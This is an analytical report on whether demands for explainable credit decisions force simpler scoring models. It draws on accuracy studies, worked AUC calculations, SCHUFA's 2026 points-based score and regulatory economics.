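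Zest is more persuasive when it questions how readable simple models are. Even a traditional underwriting model has a few dozen features, many of them ratios, and lenders already use software to work out the reasons for its refusals. An analyst also learns little from a large weight if the feature hardly varies among applicants. Additive models are still easier to explain with software, though, because they require only a choice of reference group, while models with interactions also require a rule for dividing each interaction's effect among its features.

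Rudin thinks commercial interest explains much of the demand for black boxes, since companies that charge for each prediction would lose business if a free, simple model did as well. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offenses were about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

### Using fewer features

The two sides often argue about different things because "interpretable" can refer to at least three restrictions: fewer features, no interactions, and monotone effects. A model can satisfy any one of them without the others. IBM's rules use few features but depend on interactions, credit models 1 and 3 are monotone but not additive, and a scorecard has no interactions but can include 200 features.

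Most studies measure the loss of accuracy in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Dropping features seems to reduce accuracy very little. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained models on Lending Club loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later loans. They used SHAP to find the most important features and retrained the models with only those. One of the models was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds each feature's curve from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of features.

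| AUC on Lending Club loans | All 87 features | Top 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 | not reported |
| XGBoost | 0.669 | 0.664 |
| EBM | 0.674 | 0.672 |

Adding features beyond the top ten did not substantially improve the EBM, so it could do without more than 80 percent of the 87 features. Many of these were yes-or-no columns made from a single fact, such as the borrower's state, so the percentage overstates the reduction. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune XGBoost extensively, so the EBM's small lead over it may not be meaningful.

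Lumadjeng and colleagues got a similar result for 30,000 credit card customers. They measured performance with PR-AUC, which focuses on how well a model picks out defaulters. Guessing would score 0.22 on this data. Cutting the equation from 26 features to about 12 lowered the score only from 0.380 to 0.377. Keeping only the direction of each factor's effect, without its exact weight, did not lower the score (0.381). But turning each amount into a yes-or-no condition, with points for each "yes", lowered it to 0.303. Part of that loss comes from splitting every feature at its median. A real scorecard usually divides a feature such as utilization into several bands, which keeps more of the information.

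### Leaving out interactions

Schwartz and colleagues also tested EBMs with zero to nine pairwise interaction terms. The largest improvement was 0.4 percent in the F1 score, which measures how well a model catches defaulters without too many false alarms. They conclude that some lenders could leave out interactions.

They also distrust the interactions that their model found. A pairwise term is only a correction to the two separate curves, so it doesn't show a group's total risk by itself. A plot of the term for income and loan amount seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans, but the first group's total risk can still be lower once the separate curves are added. It would be the same mistake to read the −60 in model 3 as a sign that having both marks makes an applicant safer.

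A broader comparison comes from Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They report these average AUCs:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model with curves | 0.900 |
| SHAP values turned into curves and added up | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Curves alone close half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other 0.017 to interactions. Their datasets cover subjects such as spam, wine quality and breast cancer, but none concerns credit. They excluded German Credit because most of its columns have only two values.

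Selbæk and Hammer averaged the SHAP values for each level of a feature to make a curve, then predicted outcomes by adding up the curves. This did about as well as an additive model trained directly on the outcomes. A lender that explains a complex model with separate factors therefore gives its customers roughly the information in an additive model. The lender still benefits from the complex model's extra accuracy, but the explanations don't show where that accuracy comes from.

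### Results on credit data

The historical benchmark is a 2015 study by Stefan Lessmann and others, which compared 41 types of model on several credit datasets. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026), the study's main finding was that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently had an AUC 0.03 to 0.05 higher than logistic regression.

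Newer results vary much more from one dataset to another. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, compared logistic regression with a neural network and a hybrid of the two on eight public datasets:

| AUC | Cases | Logistic regression | Neural network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 |
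| UK Credit | 30,000 | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| Thomas | 1,225 | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.597 |
| Vehicle loans | 233,154 | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| PAKDD 2010 | 50,000 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.587 |
| South German Credit | 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| MyHome loans | 7,000 | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.616 |

The network's gain was large on two datasets and ranged from −0.005 to 0.017 on the other six. CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees, typically performed about as well as the models in the table.

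The two large gains could come from curved effects as well as interactions, because plain logistic regression includes neither. The gap of 0.187 on Give Me Some Credit probably comes largely from curved effects and extreme values, which an additive model could handle. Medina-Olivares and colleagues did not include a GAM, so their results don't show how much of either gain an additive model would have captured.

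Their hybrid adds a linear part, which people can read like a scorecard, to a neural network that is restricted to what the linear part can't express. On four of the eight datasets, the linear part accounted for at least 93 percent of the variation in scores. On the Taiwan data it accounted for 53 percent, and using it alone would have changed 8 percent of the decisions. For one feature, a change that raises the risk in the linear part lowered the full model's score for 47 percent of customers. The linear part therefore describes the full model well mainly where the lender gains little from the network.

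Kanziga and colleagues found much the same with another hybrid, which uses boosted trees to correct the errors of a logistic regression. On the Taiwan data, the hybrid matched XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.775, while logistic regression alone reached 0.719. But for 65 percent of customers, the correction made up more than 30 percent of the prediction by the study's measure, so the lender still has to explain a large correction for most of them.

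Of these credit studies, only the one by Schwartz and colleagues includes a GAM with pairwise terms, and it covers a single dataset. None of the three tests a tabular foundation model, a network trained on many different tables so that it can make predictions for a new one. The published accuracy gaps could be too small if such models find patterns that boosted trees miss.

### Requiring monotone effects

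The FICO challenge required the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain features increased. Chen and colleagues consider such constraints essential for lending, both for interpretability and for legal reasons, although the notice rules described earlier don't mention them. An applicant would find it hard to accept a model that penalized her for having fewer late payments.

A monotone constraint doesn't reduce accuracy if the true effect is monotone, and can even improve it by keeping the model from fitting noise. It reduces accuracy when the true effect changes direction. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have low, medium and high utilization, and their default rates are 6, 2 and 10 percent. A model that uses only this feature and ranks the groups correctly has an AUC of 0.66. If the lender requires that predicted risk never fall as utilization rises, the best-fitting model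 predicts 4 percent for both the low and medium groups, and the AUC drops to 0.62.

The loss would usually be smaller in a full model, where other features help separate the two groups. A lender can also exempt a feature from the constraints if it expects the feature's effect to change direction, as FICO did for some of the 23 features. The credit studies above did not train the same model with and without the constraints, so they don't show how much accuracy the constraints usually lose.

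### What is 0.01 of AUC worth?

A difference of 0.01 means that the better model ranks one more pair correctly out of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. To turn this into loans, suppose 100,000 people apply and 10 percent of them would default. Suppose also that the risk scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centers are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

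AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to *d* = 0.954 and an AUC of 0.76 to *d* = 0.999. The lender can use the improvement either to reduce defaults or to approve more people:

| | AUC 0.75 | AUC 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults if it approves the safest 60,000 | 2,726 | 2,591 |
| Approvals if 4.54% of its borrowers may default | 60,000 | about 62,960 |

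If each default costs $5,000, the better model saves about $675,000 on 60,000 loans, or $11 a loan. If the lender instead keeps its default rate the same, it can approve nearly 3,000 more people. So a difference that looks negligible in a research paper can justify substantial work at a large lender, and can matter even more to the people who would otherwise be refused. Banks may also be able to hold less capital against losses. Schwartz and colleagues cite an estimate that machine learning could reduce the capital regulators require by 12.4 to 17 percent.

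The calculation is only a guide, because AUC gives equal weight to every pair of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, while a lender cares most about the ranking of applicants near its approval cutoff. If a model gains 0.01 in AUC only by ranking the worst applicants more accurately, the lender would still approve the same people.

### Why public datasets may mislead

A difference of 0.01 in AUC is also too small to detect reliably on some of the public datasets. Medina-Olivares and colleagues held back a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves 200 people for South German Credit. At that size, the standard error of an AUC near 0.82 is about 0.036. Two models tested on the same people share much of that error, but a difference of 0.005 between them is still very little evidence that one is better.

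Small datasets also make interactions harder to learn. If a tenth of applicants have high utilization, a tenth have missed a payment, and the two are independent, a dataset of 1,000 people contains about ten with both. If 30 percent of such people default, the default rate observed among those ten has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A lender with a million records has about 10,000 such people, which reduces the standard error to half a point. A combination of three equally rare, independent traits would appear about once in the small dataset and 1,000 times in the large one.

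Public datasets also tend to have fewer features than lenders use, and those features are usually ready-made summaries. Medina-Olivares and colleagues note that neither GAMs nor logistic regression can easily use the transaction histories and text that lenders now have. Lending Club's data cover only people who received loans, and Chen and colleagues report that FICO selected its applicants as being at risk. Lewontin's warning about narrow populations applies here, since an interaction that matters across all applicants may be hard to see among those selected.

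There are reasons to expect interactions to be worth more to a large lender, but the evidence is thin. The vehicle loan dataset is the largest of the eight, and the flexible models gained at most 0.01 on it. A large lender can also afford to build better features, which would help an additive model narrow the gap. Lenders and vendors with private data are best placed to settle the question, but the vendors have a reason to publish only favorable results.

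### Applicants with thin credit files

People with thin files have few or no accounts on their credit reports. A simple model could serve them badly without much effect on its overall AUC, which is calculated by comparing defaulters with non-defaulters in pairs. If people with thin files make up a tenth of each group, only 1 percent of the pairs consist of two people with thin files. If the model's AUC within those pairs fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and nothing else changed, its overall AUC would fall by 0.001.

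Kanziga and colleagues looked for a gap of this kind in survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda:

| AUC | Everyone | "Thin-file" group |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.782 |
| XGBoost | 0.873 | 0.856 |
| Hybrid | 0.869 | 0.840 |

XGBoost's advantage over logistic regression was 0.019 for everyone and 0.074 for the thin-file group. This is consistent with the simpler model losing more accuracy for people on the margins than it does on average. But the models predicted whether someone had a bank account, not whether they would repay a loan. The survey contained no credit files, so the researchers defined the thin-file group by low education, no cellphone and no formal job. Only about 37 of the group's 1,559 members in the test data had an account, and the 95 percent intervals overlap widely (0.700 to 0.852 for logistic regression and 0.785 to 0.923 for XGBoost).

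The same study found that the hybrid's readable part explained less of the prediction for some disadvantaged people. The correction made up more than 30 percent of the prediction for 68 percent of respondents with a primary education or less, compared with 36 percent of those with more schooling. If credit data showed the same pattern, a lender that dropped the correction to make its model readable would change its predictions most for people with little education. If it kept the correction, the readable part would explain those people's results least well.

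## Have demands for explanation made credit scoring simpler?

In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, introduced a score that people can calculate by hand. SCHUFA says it made this possible by reducing the number of scores and criteria. The case is directly relevant to the criticism that demand for additive explanations pushes institutions toward simpler models.

SCHUFA's old system had more than 50 scores, according to *NextGen Scoring*, heise online's news report on a 2024 SCHUFA briefing. Six industries had their own scores, other scores served particular transactions, and some customers had individual models. Consumers saw a separate "basic score", which averaged other scores and played no real part in decisions. If someone asked how a new credit card would affect her rating, SCHUFA could only say that it depended on the individual case.

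SCHUFA's new score uses twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999, with higher scores for people who pose less credit risk. BIIA, a trade association, reposted a newspaper report that SCHUFA chose the twelve from 250 possible criteria. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the earlier number of criteria at about 100. The two figures may differ because the old scores never used all 250.

### Is the score a plain sum?

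SCHUFA tells consumers that each criterion earns points that "can easily be added together". Half of the criteria look like this, going by SCHUFA's pages on payment defaults, bank inquiries, other inquiries, addresses, credit cards and bank contracts:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 (just settled) | 264 (none) |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) |
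| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) |
| Age of current address | 0 (up to seven months) | 94 (20 years) |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under six months) | 81 (15 years) |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 (under three months) | 69 (20 years) |

Both ends of the scale are consistent with a score that simply adds up the points for each criterion. Someone who has just settled a default and earns nothing on any other criterion would get 100, the lowest possible score. The six maximums in the table add up to 724, which leaves 275 points for the other six criteria.

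Suppose a woman settled a default a year ago (135 points), moved six months ago (0 points), has had two bank inquiries in the past year (44 points), and has full marks on everything else. She falls short of the maximum on these three factors by 129, 94 and 73 points, so her score is 703. Unlike the shares in credit models 1 and 3, these shortfalls are the same however she measures them. Two fewer inquiries would gain her 73 points whether or not she had moved.

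The sum has one large exception, which is that SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is outstanding. It only tells companies that the default exists, so nothing else in the person's record counts. SCHUFA also treats several bank inquiries within 28 days as one, so the effect of an inquiry depends on when the previous one was made. As with credit utilization, the designers put this interaction into the feature and kept the score additive.

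Even here, a percentage can mislead. SCHUFA says inquiries now have a weight of around 20 percent, down from 40 percent in the bank score. The two inquiry criteria carry 216 of the 999 points, or 22 percent, while payment defaults carry 264, or 26 percent. But everyone with a score gets at least 100 points for payment defaults. Of the 899 points that can differ between people, inquiries account for 24 percent and defaults for 18 percent, which puts inquiries ahead. Giving people the points avoids this problem because they don't need the percentages.

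### What did SCHUFA give up?

At the 2024 briefing, Andre Muhle, who heads SCHUFA's department for decision strategies, said that an application for a credit card used to affect six factors, including the number of cards, the age of the oldest card and the number of bank contracts. Each was highly statistically significant. SCHUFA set out to remove such interactions "as far as possible", leaving two or three factors, and to prefer monotone effects.

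Muhle may not have meant interactions in the strict sense. If one application changes six features, its total effect is hard to follow, but the model could still be a sum of six terms. Heise's report shows that SCHUFA dropped useful variables because people would have found them hard to understand, but it doesn't show whether the old scores contained interaction terms.

According to the report, the old industry scores were based on 2014 data, and newer data alone would have made them significantly better at telling good risks from bad. SCHUFA expected to lose that gain by removing features that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards. That would leave the new score about as good as the old ones, but worse than it could have been with those features.

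SCHUFA kept logistic regression rather than switching to it from a neural network or boosted trees. Its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, ruled out complex AI models because they would be harder to explain. If such models would have predicted better, SCHUFA gave up that improvement, though nobody outside the company can say how large it was.

In *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, Michael Huertas, a lawyer at PwC Legal, reports SCHUFA's claim that the new score predicts well and that customers' tests confirm it, but he gives no figure. A search found neither an AUC for the new score nor the external scientific assessment that Muhle promised in 2024.

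SCHUFA reports that 83 percent of people stay in the same score class under the new score, while 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down. These figures measure how closely the new score agrees with the old ones, not how accurate it is. The 17 percent who moved might have been in the wrong class before, or might be in the wrong class now. If the same share applied to all 68 million people in SCHUFA's files, more than 11 million would change class.

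SCHUFA could easily compare the accuracy of its old and new scores. It will keep the old scores available until the end of 2028, so it can calculate both for the same people, wait to see who defaults, and publish both AUCs. A comparison with the version that kept the hard-to-explain variables would be even more useful, because it would separate any accuracy lost by removing those variables from any gained by using newer data.

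### Did people understand it?

The federation of German consumer organizations, vzbv, examined complaints that advice centers received between March and May 2026. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), people describe scores that fell although their finances had not changed, and replies from SCHUFA that explained the procedure in general but not their own case. One man wanted to correct the age of his address and learned that he would have to pay for an official certificate. The federation selected striking cases and warns that they can't show how common such problems are.

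Many of the people who couldn't understand their new score, even though they can add it up, were asking why their rating had fallen in March. The points explain the new score exactly, but they can't explain the fall, because the difference between two scores depends on both formulas and SCHUFA had never given consumers the old one.

Other complainants seem to have understood the criteria but objected to them. One asked what his apartment had to do with his finances. Another had more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts, and received 695 points. People also lost points for switching to cheaper providers, and some said they now felt forced to plan their contracts around the score.

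A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA was treating ordinary facts of being young as risks. Biallo (2026) reports that SCHUFA says age is not a criterion. But no 22-year-old has held a credit card for 15 years, and one is unlikely to have had a bank contract for 20. Those two criteria are worth 150 points. He might have had the same disadvantage under the old system without being able to see it.

I count these complaints partly in the new score's favor, because people can only dispute a criterion they know about. But they are a poor guide to the score's accuracy, because length of residence may predict defaults even if it seems irrelevant.

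### Complexity elsewhere

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the new score was only part of what SCHUFA offers banks. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) reports that banks can also buy a separate mortgage score with different features and weights, and that SCHUFA plans more special models. Business customers can get additional data from a pool of up to 40 features, such as how many loans a person has or the size of their loan and lease obligations. Hesse describes some of the additional assessments as more complex. SCHUFA has rejected the charge that it lacks transparency, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

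IT Finanzmagazin, which had welcomed the new score, complains that consumers see one simple score while banks can use other instruments that consumers can't see. It doesn't object to the additional products themselves, since judging a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan would be a more serious problem than a lack of transparency.

A bank can feed the SCHUFA score and other data into its own model, which may combine them in any way. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports that regional banks already use additional factors, and Huertas advises firms to check whether twelve criteria are enough or whether they need other data or internal models. If they need more, the demand for explanation will have moved some of the complexity from the bureau to the bank, and an applicant who can calculate her score exactly could still not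 know why the bank refused her.

Most companies haven't yet switched to the new score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25 percent of industry-score customers use it, including eight of the 100 largest. SCHUFA expects about 50 percent to use it by the end of 2026, including 25 of the 100 largest. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching, so slow adoption doesn't show that they find the new score inaccurate.

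### Law, criticism or business?

SCHUFA presents the reform as voluntary, but Huertas notes that commentators disagree because the EU judgments on automated scoring made greater transparency hard to avoid. The dates don't settle whether the reform was voluntary. SCHUFA began the project in 2022, more than a year before the judgment of December 2023, but the case number, C-634/21, shows that the case reached the court in 2021, so SCHUFA knew about the risk when it started.

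However, the law can't explain why the reform took the form it did. The EU court said it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed their result, which SCHUFA could have done by recalculating its old scores with different data. German courts were still working out the details after the launch. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA's explanations back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). A German law with detailed requirements for scoring came only in November.

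Public criticism fits the additive form better. Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) describes a company that critics had long accused of secrecy and that was trying to improve its image with a new logo, a new website and a superficial tool. In December 2023, vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitätsscoring* (2023) called for a law requiring credit bureaus to disclose how much each piece of information affects a person's score. A table of points shows almost exactly that, but a model with interactions also needs a rule for dividing each interaction's effect among the pieces of information involved.

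SCHUFA had commercial reasons as well. The free account where people see their score is meant to attract buyers for paid services. BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* reports 83,000 additional customers and credits the appeal of subscriptions such as daily score updates. One score is presumably also cheaper to maintain than 50. The old scores needed replacing anyway, because small loans and comparison websites had become much more common since 2016.

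Muhle's remarks are better evidence of cause than any of these dates, because a company that sells predictions has little to gain by telling the public that it gave up some predictive power. He also names a variable that SCHUFA removed and gives the reason for removing it. SCHUFA's wish to be understood probably did make this score simpler. It is much less clear how much of that wish came from judges, critics or the marketing department.

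### How US banks limit their models

No US bureau or large bank seems to have gone as far as SCHUFA, but many restrict their machine-learning models before training begins. FinRegLab's framework describes several kinds of limit:

- Shallower trees, or fewer layers in a neural network.
- A maximum number of inputs for each latent feature, meaning an intermediate quantity that a network computes from the inputs.
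- Linear and monotone effects as the default, with exceptions where a different pattern is strong and intuitive.
- Fewer inputs overall. Some lenders' models have thousands, while others have dozens or hundreds.

Only some of these restrictions limit interactions. Shallower trees do, but a monotone model with ten inputs can still include interactions among all ten. Dropping an input removes its interactions along with everything else it contributed.

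Some lenders and score developers severely limit model complexity as a matter of policy. Others train models with and without a given limit and compare their accuracy and explainability. FinRegLab reports that most combine such limits with explanation tools that they apply after training. This weakens the idea that lenders must use simple models to meet the demand for reasons, since tools such as SHAP are meant to let them keep complex ones.

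Banks also have reasons to keep models simple that have nothing to do with explanation. A model with too many inputs may overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in the training data and does worse on new applicants. Every input needs quality checks, both in the historical data and in live applications, and a variable that barely improves the predictions may not be worth the work. Lenders often add features one at a time and stop when the AUC or a similar measure hardly rises. Computing capacity, staff expertise and the size of the compliance team matter too. On older systems, employees may have to rewrite a model's logic by hand before the bank can use it, which is much easier with a short formula.

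A list of restrictions therefore doesn't show how many were adopted to make models explainable. Suppose a bank limits its trees to a depth of three. If trees of depth six would have overfitted, the limit doesn't reduce accuracy, and the bank would have set it anyway. The demand for explanation has an effect only if the bank sets the limit below the depth that predicts best.

FinRegLab also questions how transparent traditional models are. A developer may have four similar measures of an applicant's credit limits, covering cards the applicant is responsible for, cards the applicant is only authorized to use, store cards, and revolving credit in general. A typical regression would keep one or two. The developer may not know what risk each measure captures, and usually records the reasons for including a variable more carefully than the reasons for leaving one out. The formula is easy to read,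 but it doesn't show whether a different choice of measures would have been better for some applicants.

### Equifax's constrained networks

In 2018 Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, launched NeuroDecision Technology, a system for building credit scores with neural networks under monotone constraints. The system is a compromise between simpler models and unconstrained neural networks, which the company says gave consumers nonsensical explanations. For example, a notice might have told someone that she had too few late payments or had paid down too much debt.

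A common way to ensure that more missed payments never lower a neural network's risk score is to allow no path from missed payments to the score whose weights have a negative product. This works if each unit's output never falls as its total input rises, as in a ReLU network, because an increase in missed payments can then lower the score only through a path with a negative product.

The constraint leaves plenty of room for interactions. Model 1 passes, because its score is

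10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ + 40 × max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1),

and all the weights on its paths are positive. Model 3 passes as well if one writes it as

60 − 60 × max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂),

where the two minus signs on each path cancel. The constrained network can therefore give a reason that points in a sensible direction, but the lender still has to decide how to divide 60 points between two factors that work together.

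Equifax's claim is plausible, since any model flexible enough to fit noise will sometimes get the direction of an effect wrong. But Equifax sells the constrained product, so it benefits if lenders believe the unconstrained alternative is unusable. Its claim also doesn't show how often the odd explanations occurred, or whether the odd patterns were errors. Where the true effect changes direction, as with the U-shaped utilization curve, a surprising reason may be correct.

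### Has explainability slowed adoption?

If demands for explanation were a severe obstacle, lenders should have had trouble adopting machine learning. FinRegLab reports that US institutions adopted it decades ago for tasks such as fraud detection, but that they, and banks in particular, were slower to use it in underwriting because of "a mix of regulatory and technical considerations". Banks are now more willing to use it because they want more accurate predictions and more customers, the tools have improved, and bank account records offer new information about people with little credit history.

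This pattern is consistent with the need for explanations having held back complex credit models, since a bank doesn't have to send a fraudster a notice explaining its decision. But credit models differ from fraud models in other ways. A lender has to wait a year or two to learn whether its predictions were right, and it can lose a lot of money on a bad model before then.

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms about AI. Three quarters were using it, up from 58 percent in 2022. The firms ranked data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint. The largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of the models, followed by a shortage of skills. Explainability did not top either list, and 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI they were using, largely because other companies had built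 it.

Those answers suggest that firms will often adopt systems they can't fully explain. They are weak evidence about lending, because the survey covered insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and all uses of AI, from customer service to fraud detection. A firm may use a model it only partly understands to sort emails but refuse to use it for loan decisions. To test this, a survey would have to ask lenders which credit models they had rejected and why.

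SCHUFA gave an unusually clear reason for keeping its model simple. It had data on nearly every adult in Germany, enough to train any model it liked, but its chief executive said it stayed with logistic regression because switching would have meant losing explainability.

### When is a simplicity rule worth its cost?

Suppose regulators went further and required every lender to use a model that people can read. Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess (2021) analyze such a rule in *Unpacking the Black Box*, an economic model of how to regulate algorithms. A lender chooses an algorithm, and its interests differ somewhat from the regulator's. The regulator might care more about creditworthy people whom the lender refuses, for example, or about racial disparities. The regulator can take in only a limited amount of information about the algorithm, and has three options:

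- Allow only algorithms simple enough to inspect completely.
- Allow complex algorithms and ask for a general explanation of how they behave on average.
- Allow complex algorithms and ask for a targeted explanation, which covers the point where the lender's interests and the regulator's diverge.

They find that the simplicity rule is inefficient if the conflict of interest is limited and complex algorithms perform sufficiently better than simple ones. General explanations are usually not optimal either, but targeted explanations can achieve the best possible outcome.

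A stripped-down version shows the trade-off. Let *C* be the harm from the accuracy that a simple model gives up. Let *M* be the harm that the lender would do with a complex model and no oversight, and *s* the share of that harm that an audit prevents. Then the simplicity rule is worse than the audit when

*C* > (1 − *s*) × *M*.

If *C* is 20 and *M* is 50, an audit that prevents 40 percent of the harm leaves 30, so the simplicity rule is better. An audit that prevents 90 percent leaves only 5, and the simplicity rule is much worse. So the choice between the audit and the simplicity rule depends on the quality of the audit as well as the accuracy of the models.

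Interactions are one reason a general explanation can fail. Suppose half of all applicants have thin credit files, half live in district A, and the two are independent. A model adds 10 risk points for people in district A with thin files and for people elsewhere with thick files, and subtracts 10 points for everyone else. On average, neither district nor file thickness makes any difference, so a summary with one curve per factor would be flat for both. Yet someone with a thin file gets 20 more risk points in district A than elsewhere. An examiner worried about that district will find the penalty by comparing thin-file applicants inside and outside it.

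Blattner and colleagues also tested the argument on consumer lending data. Complex models with targeted oversight did better than simple, transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator. This is probably the best argument against a general simplicity rule, but it requires a regulator that knows where its interests diverge from the lender's, can measure the result, has access to the model, and wants to investigate. The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July 2026, so an audit for racial disparities under that rule now has much less purpose, and *s* may be close to zero for that kind of harm.

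The analysis judges a rule by the lending decisions it produces, so it leaves out people's ability to check their own scores, which SCHUFA's critics wanted. If millions of people can recalculate their scores, they can find errors in their records that no regulator would notice. In the inequality, this would lower the harm under the simplicity rule below *C*, perhaps by enough to change the result in some cases. Applicants may also value being able to check a decision even when it is correct.

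### What would show causation?

The strongest evidence would be a rule change that affects only some lenders, followed by a change in those lenders' models. A researcher would need each model's tree depth, number of inputs, interaction sizes and AUC from before and after the rule change. Banks and their supervisors have these records but rarely publish them. Neither FinRegLab nor Blattner and colleagues follow lenders through such a change, and no published study seems to have done so.

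Banks and nonbank lenders in the US both have to give reasons under Regulation B, yet FinRegLab reports that nonbanks are more likely to use models with thousands of inputs, while banks tend to favor smaller ones. This requirement can't explain the difference by itself, because it applies to both groups. Closer supervision of banks might explain it, as might banks' older computer systems or greater dislike of risk.

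A researcher could use the events of April 2026 to separate these explanations. Regulators replaced the old guidance on model risk with a version that banks can ignore without criticism, but did not change the notice rules. If supervision kept banks' models small, they should now grow faster than those of nonbanks. If computer systems or overfitting were the reason, little should change. FinRegLab's framework, published the same month, can serve as a rough description of practice before the new guidance could affect it. The researcher would still have to allow for other causes, since better tools and cheaper computing could make banks catch up anyway.

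One could isolate the effect of the notice rules by comparing businesses on either side of the $1 million revenue limit, above which lenders owe written reasons only on request. If notices make models simpler, lenders that build separate models for larger businesses should use more inputs and interactions in those models than in their models for businesses just under the limit. But many lenders probably use one model for both groups, so any simplification made for the smaller businesses would also apply to the larger ones.
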